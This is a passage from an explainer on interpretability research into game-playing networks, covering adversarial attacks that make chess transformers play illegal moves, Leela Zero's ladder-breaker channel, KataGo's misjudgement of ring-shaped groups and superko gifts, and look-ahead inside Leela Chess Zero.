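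| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | White plays at random | White searches for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 16 million human, tested after 60 random moves | – | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model trained on 10 million random games almost always plays legally in ordinary games, yet the attacker could nearly always make it play an illegal move. The model trained on human games looks much more robust until it starts from an unfamiliar position. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that its moves normally bring the game back towards positions like those in its training data, so it seldom reaches positions where it would fail. This fits the idea of rules with gaps, although they didn't look for rule neurons in their models.

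Some of the failures are less interesting than the table might suggest, because a transformer also failed if it declared the game over too early. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the attacker forced an illegal move in about 45% of games and a premature end in about 50%. Many models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't rely on a general representation of the board, which wouldn't depend on the length of the game. But some of the models they built with a different transformer design, LLaMA, could still play legally beyond that point, so the unreliability may have more to do with how the original design handles long sequences of moves.

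Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types:

1. moving a piece from an empty square
2. moving an opponent's piece
3. moving a piece that can't move, for example because it is blocked or because the player has to answer a check
4. moving a piece in a direction it can't go, such as a rook diagonally
5. other illegal moves, such as jumping over a piece or castling when the rules forbid it
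6. producing something that isn't a move
7. ending the game too early

Only types 1 and 2 clearly point to a wrong board. Types 3 and 5 were always among the most common, and either a wrong board or a badly applied rule could cause them. The strongest attacker produced more errors of types 3, 4 and 5 than the others. In models trained on random games, and in models trained to predict all the legal moves at once, most illegal moves were king moves. In models trained in the usual way on large collections of human or engine games, most were pawn moves.

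### Whether the probed board causes the illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity also built an attacker that chose White's moves to make a linear probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. It made the probe less accurate but was poor at causing illegal moves. Against the model trained on human games, it caused them in only about 6% of games. When the transformer chose White's moves as well, with any illegal ones corrected, the failure rate was 28.7%.

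They then checked whether the illegal moves in these games would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. If wrong boards caused the errors, most of these moves should have been legal there. Only 14% were for the transformer trained on 10 million random games, and 19% for the one trained on 16 million human games. For the models trained on 500,000 games, 30% to 39% were, so a wrong board may explain more of the errors in weaker models.

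In another experiment, the transformer and the probe were trained together to improve the network's internal representation of the board. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy on pieces rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but the strongest attacker still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% before. A model can therefore make illegal moves even when a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly.

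Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal role in most of their models. This seems to contradict the editing experiments in Othello and those in Karvonen's (2024) *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Karvonen trained transformers on the text of 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. He found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the activations. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low before the edit mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece.

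Much of the disagreement may come from the researchers studying different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move and makes little further use of the board. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his smaller, eight-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board if he edited the fifth layer and 42.5% if he edited the last, compared with 41.0% with no edit. The board representation at the last layer can therefore have almost no effect on the move even if the one at a middle layer has a large effect.

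Balogh and Jelasity's evidence is still useful for diagnosing errors, because it shows that the correct board is often available somewhere in the network even when the model makes an illegal move. In well-trained models, the error more likely comes from how later layers use the board, or from a shortcut that bypasses it. A more direct test would be to copy board activations, one layer at a time, from a similar position where the model plays legally.

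### A chess model that infers the players' skill

A sequence model can learn to make legal moves without learning to play well. The synthetic version of Othello-GPT learned from random games, so nothing in its training favored good moves over bad ones. Karvonen's larger model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and does favor good moves, but it is far weaker than Leela, which receives the board directly and learns from games it plays to win. Against Stockfish at its lowest setting, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, his model scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win.

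When each game began with 20 random moves, the score dropped to 16.7%. The model may have been unable to keep track of such strange positions. Karvonen proposed another explanation, that the model had learned to predict what people would play, and people who reach such positions are usually bad at chess. It may therefore have predicted bad moves because they were the most likely continuation.

He first checked whether the model represents the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. He then computed a skill direction by subtracting the model's average activations over 2,000 low-skill games from its average activations over 2,000 high-skill games. Adding this direction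 during play raised the score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%.

The same steering raised the score from the normal starting position by only 2.7 points, to 72.3%. This supports Karvonen's explanation, since a direction that simply improved the model's chess should have helped in both settings. The probe's classification of the random games is weaker evidence, because the probe has only two possible labels and games with 20 random moves resemble neither group in its training data.

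Steering recovered about half of the lost score, and it is unclear how much of the rest the model could have regained. The reader who raised the point about board accuracy also suggested that random openings may push any player's score towards 50%, because they often give one side a large advantage. That can't explain the 16.7% score, but it could mean that 43.2% is closer to the model's full strength than it looks. Having another program of similar strength play from the same positions would settle this.

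Subtracting the skill direction had the opposite effect. From the normal starting position, the model's score fell from 69.6% to 11.9%, although more than 98% of its moves were still legal.

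## Ladders in Go, and a repetition rule the network ignores

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from Leela Chess Zero, receives the position of every stone, so unlike Othello-GPT it doesn't have to work out what is on the board. It still has to work out what follows from the position, such as whether a chase across the board will end in a capture.

A ladder is the most common chase in Go. The attacker puts a small group in atari. The defender plays on the group's last liberty, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them to put it in atari again. As the players repeat this, the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. At the edge the defender runs out of room, and the attacker captures the group.

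A ladder breaker is a defender's stone in the path of the ladder. When the chase reaches it, the chased group connects to it, gains liberties and escapes. The attacker is left with a long trail of weak stones, so starting a ladder that doesn't work can lose the game.

### Why ladders are hard for programs

Beginners learn ladders early because nearly every move is forced. They can trace the diagonal by eye and see whether anything is in the way. Wang and colleagues point out that, for a program, the same ladder can take dozens of moves and depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

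In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a program using AlphaZero's method and tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training. An earlier version had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The program's handling of ladders improved unevenly, getting worse each time the researchers reduced the learning rate and then recovering. It still made mistakes late in training, even when they raised its search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move. The researchers suspected that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead.

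David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave a more specific explanation in *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, a 2019 forum discussion. The groups in a ladder are small, and networks count the liberties of small groups well, but they have difficulty learning that a stone far away along a diagonal, across empty space, could matter. Search can work out the ladder but must do so again in every line of play it examines, whereas a person reads the ladder once and remembers the answer. KataGo avoids most of the problem by using a separate program to work out ladders and supply the results to the network.

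### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

Leela Zero has no such help, but it can judge simple ladders. In 2023 Haoxing Du studied how its network does this without search. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are board-sized grids of activations.

Du made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the start of a ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one had a breaker. Du measured the log probability that the network gave to the move continuing the ladder. The breaker sharply reduced the average, from −0.925 to −3.375, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

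Before looking for the cause, Du used a version of the logit lens to check whether activations in different layers are comparable. The best moves began to stand out by about layer 10, although the full output didn't closely resemble the final one until after layer 30. Sandmann and colleagues note that Du measured only how far each layer's probabilities diverged from the final ones. Du also found that many channels hold the same kind of information across many layers, and used its layout to correctly predict when the network would pass. If a channel keeps its role, it makes sense to patch it across several layers at once.

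Du copied activations from the run on the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. Du then measured how much each patch lowered the ladder move's log probability, as a percentage of the drop caused by adding the breaker.

Patching each channel through all the layers showed that 104 of the 256 had an effect below 1%. Du then used path patching to see which layers mattered. Layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the output, but changes in roughly the first five had a very large effect through later layers. This suggested that the early layers compute something about the breaker that the rest of the network uses.

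Most of that information passes through a single channel, 118. Patching it in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. Given the averages above, that is equivalent to lowering the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch changes only 1,805 numbers, one for each of the board's 361 points in each of five layers. Patching the next most important channel, 244, in the same layers had an effect of 15.7%.

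The network also detects the breaker about as early as it can. Each layer contains two convolutions that combine neighbouring points, so information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4.

### What the ladder study leaves unexplained

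Channel 118, which Du describes as holding the network's judgement of the ladder, seems to indicate only that a stone is in the way, whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy network's output changed completely, while channel 118 stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network, which Du didn't identify, has to detect the ladder and combine that information with channel 118's.

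It is also unclear how channel 118 gets its information. Du found 154 layer-channel combinations, spread over 89 channels, that help to produce this information. Together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, about two-fifths of channel 118's effect.

After layer 4, many middle layers each contribute a little, while some late layers have the opposite effect, making the network less confident in a ladder that works. Making a complete map would mean choosing among 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. Du decided that this would take too much computation and that the map would be too large to mean much to a person.

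These results all cover ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional network isn't built to treat a rotated board as the same position, so it has to learn each of the four directions separately. Naomi Bashkansky and another researcher on the project found that the other three directions seem to have similar early indicators of their own. A network could therefore have a fault in only one direction, which researchers could check by rotating a position it misjudges.

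The study explains a correct judgement rather than a blunder, but it suggests where to look for a blunder's cause. If Leela Zero starts a ladder that a breaker defeats, channel 118 may have failed to detect the breaker, or later layers may have given its signal too little weight. Patching in the channel from a similar position that the network judges correctly could help show which happened. Du found that the network was much worse at judging ladders that began shorter or longer than the two lengths in the study, and those failures would suit this test. Du attributes the errors on longer ladders to their being rare in training, since players almost never play a ladder out.

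Mistakes in real games can also involve breakers that are much less obvious than a single stone. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), a forum post, shows a position where KataGo chose a losing move after more than 500,000 visits because it misjudged a later ladder as working. An older KataGo network evaluated the same ladder correctly. Wu replied that the newer network seemed to be misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder. A channel that detects a stone on the diagonal might not help in this position, because the breaker may depend on moves not yet played.

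### Large groups in atari

Leela Zero also makes mistakes about liberties. Wu has pointed to positions where it fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a particular move would put the group in atari. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a forum user describes a related failure. Leela Zero estimated its winning chances as high as 90% but missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Raising the search to 10,000 visits didn't help.

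An exact count must include every liberty of a group, however far the group stretches, and count each only once even if several stones touch it. Wu believes that Leela Zero's network learns heuristics layered on other heuristics rather than a general method for this. He thinks they are right almost all the time but can fail in the many unusual arrangements that self-play rarely produces. Such heuristics would resemble the local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT, although no one has traced Leela Zero's atari errors to particular rules.

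Wu's best evidence comes from changing the input. He reported in 2019 that giving a network the liberty counts directly removed its blind spots about liberty shortages, as far as he could tell, but barely improved its judgement of ladders. The two weaknesses therefore seem to have different causes, even though both involve groups that are one move from capture. Another participant in the same discussion blamed a defect in how Leela Zero was trained on ataris and illegal moves. Wu's result doesn't rule that out, since correct counts in the input might also make up for bad training.

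Researchers who look inside the network for a liberty counter may be looking for the wrong quantity. Wu, a strong Go player, expects the network to track something closer to the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. If a group has two liberties, but the opponent can't safely fill either without first making a connecting move elsewhere, the capture takes three moves. In such positions, the network would appear wrong when tested with a probe trained on literal counts, even if its judgement was sound. Wu recommends studying eyes first, because a group needs only two of them to live and the count is less ambiguous. Eyes may also matter more in the ring-shaped groups that KataGo loses.

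### Two stones for nothing

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in KataGo that does not involve rings. They trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one fixed opponent, against a KataGo network from December 2023. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones when the rules prevented KataGo from capturing one in return.

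Go players call the pattern "sending two, returning one". Suppose A, B and C are neighbouring points in a row, with Black's stones around A and B and White's stones around C. White has a stone on B, and A and C are empty.

1. White plays A. This is the gift, because White now has two stones whose only liberty is C.
2. Black plays C and captures both.
3. White wants to play B, which would capture Black's stone on C. But the board would then be exactly as it was before step 1.

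Most rule sets have a superko rule, which forbids repeated positions so that games can't go on forever. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, so White can't recapture. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move. White was to move before the gift and Black would be to move after the recapture, so situational superko would allow it. This pattern is one of the main cases where the two versions differ in practice. *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* lists positions where superko stopped a program from playing its chosen move. Most of them had this pattern, and situational superko would have allowed the move in all of those.

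The adversary arranges for the gift to save a group that should be dead. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one game in which KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. After move 263, the adversary had one eye at the top of the board and needed one more. KataGo made the gift at move 344, the adversary captured at 345, and superko stopped KataGo from recapturing. Move 347 gave the group its second eye. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

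A human player would not offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues found the mistake especially strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules and its network has an input marking moves that superko forbids. But that input covers only the current turn. When KataGo is choosing a move and could make the gift, the recapture is still two moves away and isn't marked, so the network has to predict that the rule will matter.

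### Testing whether the network uses the rule

Go is played under several repetition rules, so KataGo's network receives the current one as input along with the board. This let Wu change the rule while keeping the board the same. He reported that the network's predictions in the gift positions didn't vary with the superko rule.

In this minimal pair, the correct answer changes with the rule. When the recapture decides whether a large group lives, the gift is a disaster under positional superko but not under situational superko. A network that gives both cases the same evaluation must be wrong about at least one. Identical evaluations would also make it unlikely that the network computes that the recapture is illegal but gives this too little weight, because its predictions should then shift a little when the rule changes.

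These predictions don't depend on a rule that should affect them. Wu didn't locate a component responsible, and activation patching between the two rules couldn't have found one, because patching divides by the difference between the two outputs, which is zero here. With ladders, the output did change, so Du could trace the change back to a channel. For this fault, a probe could still show whether the network represents the illegal recapture without using it, or never computes it.

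Wu guesses that the network ignores superko because the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but the moves usually happen in a different order and the shape is harmless, so the network may have learned that it is always harmless. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the problem isn't specific to the network that the adversary attacked.

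The test explains why the network misses the danger of giving up the two stones, but not why KataGo gives them up. Tseng and colleagues note that the sacrifice gains nothing even without superko. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, reproduced the attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. In those games the trap was ready, but KataGo didn't give up the stones. The researchers suspect that KataGo does so only when no other move looks much more valuable and its search hasn't gone far enough into the local fight to find the disaster.

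## Why Go programs misjudge groups of stones that form a ring

KataGo's best-known weakness involves cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a large ring. Some enemy stones sit inside the ring and others surround it. If the ring runs out of liberties, its owner can lose dozens of stones at once. KataGo often treats such a group as safe when a beginner could see that it is in danger.

### A weak program that beats a strong one

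Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary's network started with random parameters and learned only from the adversary's own moves. Its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers had also stopped KataGo from passing too early, a mistake their previous adversary had exploited to win.

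Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 of its test games when KataGo played without search, and it usually won even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any person.

The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and finished with a novice's rank of about 17 kyu.

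After 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to build a large group with few liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the method almost never worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Rings became the main target from about 270 million steps, and near the end of training the adversary learned to create threats that search also missed. KataGo's network therefore misjudges several kinds of large group, but its errors about rings are much harder for search to correct.

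### One game from trap to capture

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have been well ahead.

At move 20, the adversary started a small square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. It placed most of its other stones near the edges, which left KataGo dominating the centre. The researchers suspect this helped the adversary later, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

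At move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's. Over the next hundred moves or so, it led KataGo into building a group that looped around the "dead" stones in the top left, while gradually closing in from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The researchers think even someone who had played for a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

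In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly first. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the KGS server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large handicap. In these games, he built a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring from outside, and made the capture certain before the program reacted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that other people reproduced the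 attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion among Go players, one participant posts a win over KataGo running a much smaller search of 50 playouts per move.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wu entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source program, and all three badly misjudged them. The trained adversary still did much worse against other programs than against KataGo, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was probably worse at leading them into ring positions because it had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's replies when playing them.

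### Counting liberties one stone at a time

Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting that works on ordinary groups but fails on rings. A convolution combines data only from neighbouring points, so information about a long group has to pass along it over many layers. A simple way to count the group's liberties is to pass two running totals along it, one in each direction, adding each stone's liberties in turn.

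For a line of stones numbered from left to right, let ℓ_i be the number of liberties beside stone i, R_i the count it passes to the right and L_i the count it passes to the left. Then

R_i = ℓ_i + R_{i−1}

L_i = ℓ_i + L_{i+1}

total at stone i = ℓ_i + R_{i−1} + L_{i+1}

Suppose four stones, A, B, C and D, form an open chain. A has one liberty, C has two, and B and D have none. A and C share none, so the group has three liberties. A passes 1 to B, B passes 1 to C, and C adds its own 2 and passes 3 to D. D has no other neighbour, so its total is 3, which is correct. The other stones also reach 3, and further steps don't change the totals.

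If D also connects back to A and no liberties change, D receives one count through C and another through A, and both include all three liberties. A real ring would need more stones, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the ring has no end, the counts also keep going round it and adding the same liberties again.

| Steps of message passing | D's total in the open chain | D's total in the ring |
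|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 | 3 | 18 |

Each full circuit of the ring adds six to the count, three from each direction, although the group still has only three liberties. The method also works on a branching group if no branch connects back to another, because each liberty then has only one route to any given stone.

To count liberties correctly around a ring, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. Wu compares the failure to do so to a common programming mistake, where a program that explores a graph without recording where it has been works on a tree but fails on a loop. He expects small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, to cause no trouble, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such shapes appear constantly in training.

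The example is much simpler than a real network. Each of KataGo's layers has its own learned weights, so the count doesn't have to grow by the same amount each time around the ring, and the network may never compute an actual number of liberties.

### Counting eyes twice

Wu gave an earlier version of this idea under his username, lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*. He suggested that the network in effect adds up "eyes and/or liberties" along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. Because a ring has no ends, the network would count the same eyes repeatedly.

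Counting eyes twice could mislead the network more than counting liberties twice. A group with six liberties looks stronger than one with three, but the opponent can still capture it, whereas a group with two eyes is permanently alive. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it twice, the group appears to need no defence, which would fit KataGo's extreme confidence.

KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input, so it shouldn't need to work out the basic number itself. This makes it harder to explain the misjudgments by liberties alone, and errors about eyes would help explain them. The network still has to estimate how many moves a capture would actually take and whether the group can make two eyes, and either calculation could go wrong on a ring. When Wu chose ring positions for KataGo to train on, he varied both the liberties and the eyes.

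### Whether the ring itself matters

The error might instead come from the enemy stones inside the ring. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested that KataGo treats these stones as dead and doesn't account for the liberties they take from the group around them. Wu was commenting on an article whose writer doubted his explanation for a related reason: KataGo can solve simpler problems in which some of a group's liberties lie inside it.

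Wu replied that those problems don't contain a large ring. He had edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group still enclosed the inner stones but no longer connected back to itself, and the misjudgement consistently disappeared. It didn't matter whether most of the group's liberties were outside the ring or shared with the stones inside it. These edits are good evidence that the ring triggers the error, but they don't show that the network is counting anything twice.

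In the game described above, KataGo misjudged its ring while the ring was still missing one stone. If the network passed counts only between touching stones, the gap should have stopped them. Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. This would make sense if it treats stones as connected when the opponent can't easily separate them, as Go players do.

Double counting should always make a ring look too safe, whichever player owns it. *Potential rank inflation on OGS* gives an example in which KataGo failed to kill a ring-shaped group belonging to the adversary. Double counting would predict this failure, since KataGo would be overestimating the safety of the adversary's group instead of its own. A living ring that KataGo wrongly judged to be dead would be evidence against the hypothesis.

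### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason appear in less than 0.1% of natural games. At that rate, a training run of 4.2 million games would include fewer than 4,200 with such rings, and these would vary in shape and size. He says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

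Even when a ring does appear, the faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. One example, from lightvector, is a shape called a two-headed dragon. An eye is false if the opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening the stones on one side. In a ring, those stones may also connect to the rest of the group the long way round, so false eyes can work as real ones and keep the group alive. The network would then be right to call the group safe, and training would have no error to correct.

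A correct rule would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, so training is unlikely to produce one when it would matter in so few positions. When KataGo's developers later started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, its judgement of many rings changed greatly within two months. This supports the idea that ring positions had been too rare in training, although we would also expect this change if the original error had nothing to do with counting.

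Wu is more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples are the main reasons for the error, even if the details about counting are wrong. He says he has no "explicit evidence or confirmation" that the network learned the faulty rule.

### What changes inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for signs of the error. They made three minimal pairs of positions, each with a complete ring in one position and a broken or unfinished ring in the other:

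- a simple board that they built by hand, where they swapped the colours of a few stones
- a position from a game between a member of the team and KataGo, where they changed the colour of one stone
- a position based on one of the adversary's games, where they moved one stone by one point

The changes did not affect the best move, which player was ahead or the fate of any group, and they altered the score by at most one point. In the first two pairs the ring was doomed, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently even though the correct evaluations were almost identical. In the third pair the ring was safe. The fourth pair was a control in which the ring was already broken in both positions, and moving a stone did not affect it.

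They also compared nine versions of KataGo from different points in its training. One was the version that the adversary had learned to beat. Four were earlier and four were later, and the last two had trained on ring positions and judged some of them better. All nine evaluated the position from the team member's game without search. At each layer, the researchers computed

d = max |a_other − a_attacked| / max |a_attacked|

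where a_attacked is the activations of the version that the adversary had learned to beat and a_other those of another version.

The versions were similar up to about layer 11 of the 40-block network. The last version then began to differ from the others, more clearly from layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel before comparing them, both retrained versions separated from the rest after layer 21. The researchers took this as a sign that the misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. But the comparison shows where retraining changed the network most, which isn't necessarily where the error began. Retraining could have left an early mistake in place and added a correction in a later layer.

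Two of the 256 channels at layer 26 stood out. The researchers call them M4 and K15, after their positions in a plot of the channels. On the ring position, both differed across the whole board between the attacked version and the last retrained one. They also changed within the attacked version when the ring was broken. They stood out less in the pair where the ring was safe, and not at all in the control.

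The control makes it unlikely that the channels respond to just any small change on the board. But breaking the ring also changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and M4 and K15 may reflect that estimate. That would explain why they change everywhere on the board, why the effect is weaker when the ring is safe, and why the sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is. Comparing two positions with different winners but no ring in either would help show whether the channels respond to the ring or to the estimate.

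The researchers warn that M4 and K15 may not be the root cause, because the versions begin to differ several layers earlier. They also didn't patch or remove the channels to see whether the evaluation changed, whereas Haoxing Du's ladder study did patch channels.

In the same discussion as Wu, Du called the ring error an obvious problem for interpretability and guessed that a rough explanation wouldn't be hard to find, but had not studied it. Another group that looked at liberty counting "didn't get very far". None of these researchers traced the error through a circuit from the stones to the evaluation. If Wu is right about counting, tracing it might reveal activations that keep growing from layer to layer on a complete ring but level off on a broken one.

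### Replacing the convolutions

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all use convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause of the errors. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches. Attention lets any patch take information from any other in a single layer, so a count doesn't have to pass from stone to stone. Before this test, Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

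The transformer had 16 layers and used patches of two by two points. It kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, but it learned only from games generated by transformers, so it couldn't copy the mistake from a convolutional network's games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it plays about as well as the best human players, and that with 65,536 it plays better than they do. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

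The transformer-based Go program has the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary is so weak that it shouldn't beat a program of this strength at all. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

*Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one of the new adversary's wins. The adversary had finished its inner group by move 49, but the transformer didn't complete the ring around it until move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally have saved the ring. The adversary then built another group in the emptied space. By move 283 the ring was lost, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring attack.

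Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network with the same settings as their transformer. The new adversary also beat this network often, so it wasn't exploiting a fault found only in transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which may mean transformers are slightly more resistant.

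The experiment shows that the weakness doesn't require a purely convolutional network. KataGo could still be passing counts around the ring as Wu describes. A transformer could learn a similar rule, adding up the liberties or eyes of connected stones over several layers without recording which it had already counted. Wu expects networks to learn that rule more readily partly because it needs less memory, which is also true for transformers. The two kinds of network could fail for different reasons, but a shared cause seems more likely.

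The new adversary often beat the transformer even on 13-by-13 boards, where rings are shorter, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. These results are evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to judge a ring that covers much of the board. The researchers doubt that a few more layers would help but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. They also cite another team's network, which combines convolutions with a transformer. It handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

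Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the most likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these traps, which agrees with the part of Wu's explanation about scarce examples. The adversary gives some further support, because its network is convolutional and has only six blocks, yet it learned to exploit rings after training on games full of them. However, it may not have learned a general rule. In four of ten losses that the Go expert examined, the adversary could have captured KataGo's ring straight away or on its next turn but did not, and Wang and colleagues suggest it may sometimes misjudge rings itself.

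## How Leela Chess Zero finds a winning move and then rejects it

In Leela Chess Zero's network, a winning move often ranks first in the middle layers but drops from first place before the output. Sandmann and colleagues call positions where this happens "forgotten puzzles". They argue that the network finds the winning move by looking ahead, and that a learned preference for safe play then outweighs it. In KataGo's network, by contrast, researchers have not found a correct judgement of a ring anywhere.

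This explanation requires the network to look ahead without search, an ability earlier researchers had tested on puzzles it solves. All the experiments use the policy network alone. Its 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

### Looking ahead without search

Jenner and colleagues give an example in which White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

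The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a smaller, weaker network doesn't. Simple rules of thumb are least likely to work in these positions. For each one, they replaced the network's activations with those from a slightly altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most because the two inputs differed only there. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) became important. In the late layers, the square of the first move (g6) mattered most. At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The rook is still on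 d4, so the activations for h4 must contain information about a move that White hasn't played yet.

The output head reads only the two squares of the move it is scoring, so information about h4 must reach one of the knight's squares before the move is scored. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they set that weight alone to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 is equivalent to the move's probability dropping from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

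Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do once it arrived. In 22 of the network's 360 heads, the weights resemble the moves of a knight, in 27 those of a bishop and in 29 those of a rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's square. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

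Together with the probe that predicts the third move with 92% accuracy, these experiments are good evidence that the network uses future moves. But they cover an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also don't describe the full procedure the network uses, or test whether it compares one line with another.

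### Longer lines and competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz studied both the longer lines and the comparison. Probes could decode the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, which seems to be close to the network's limit. Patching the fifth move's square usually changed the probability of the first move, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

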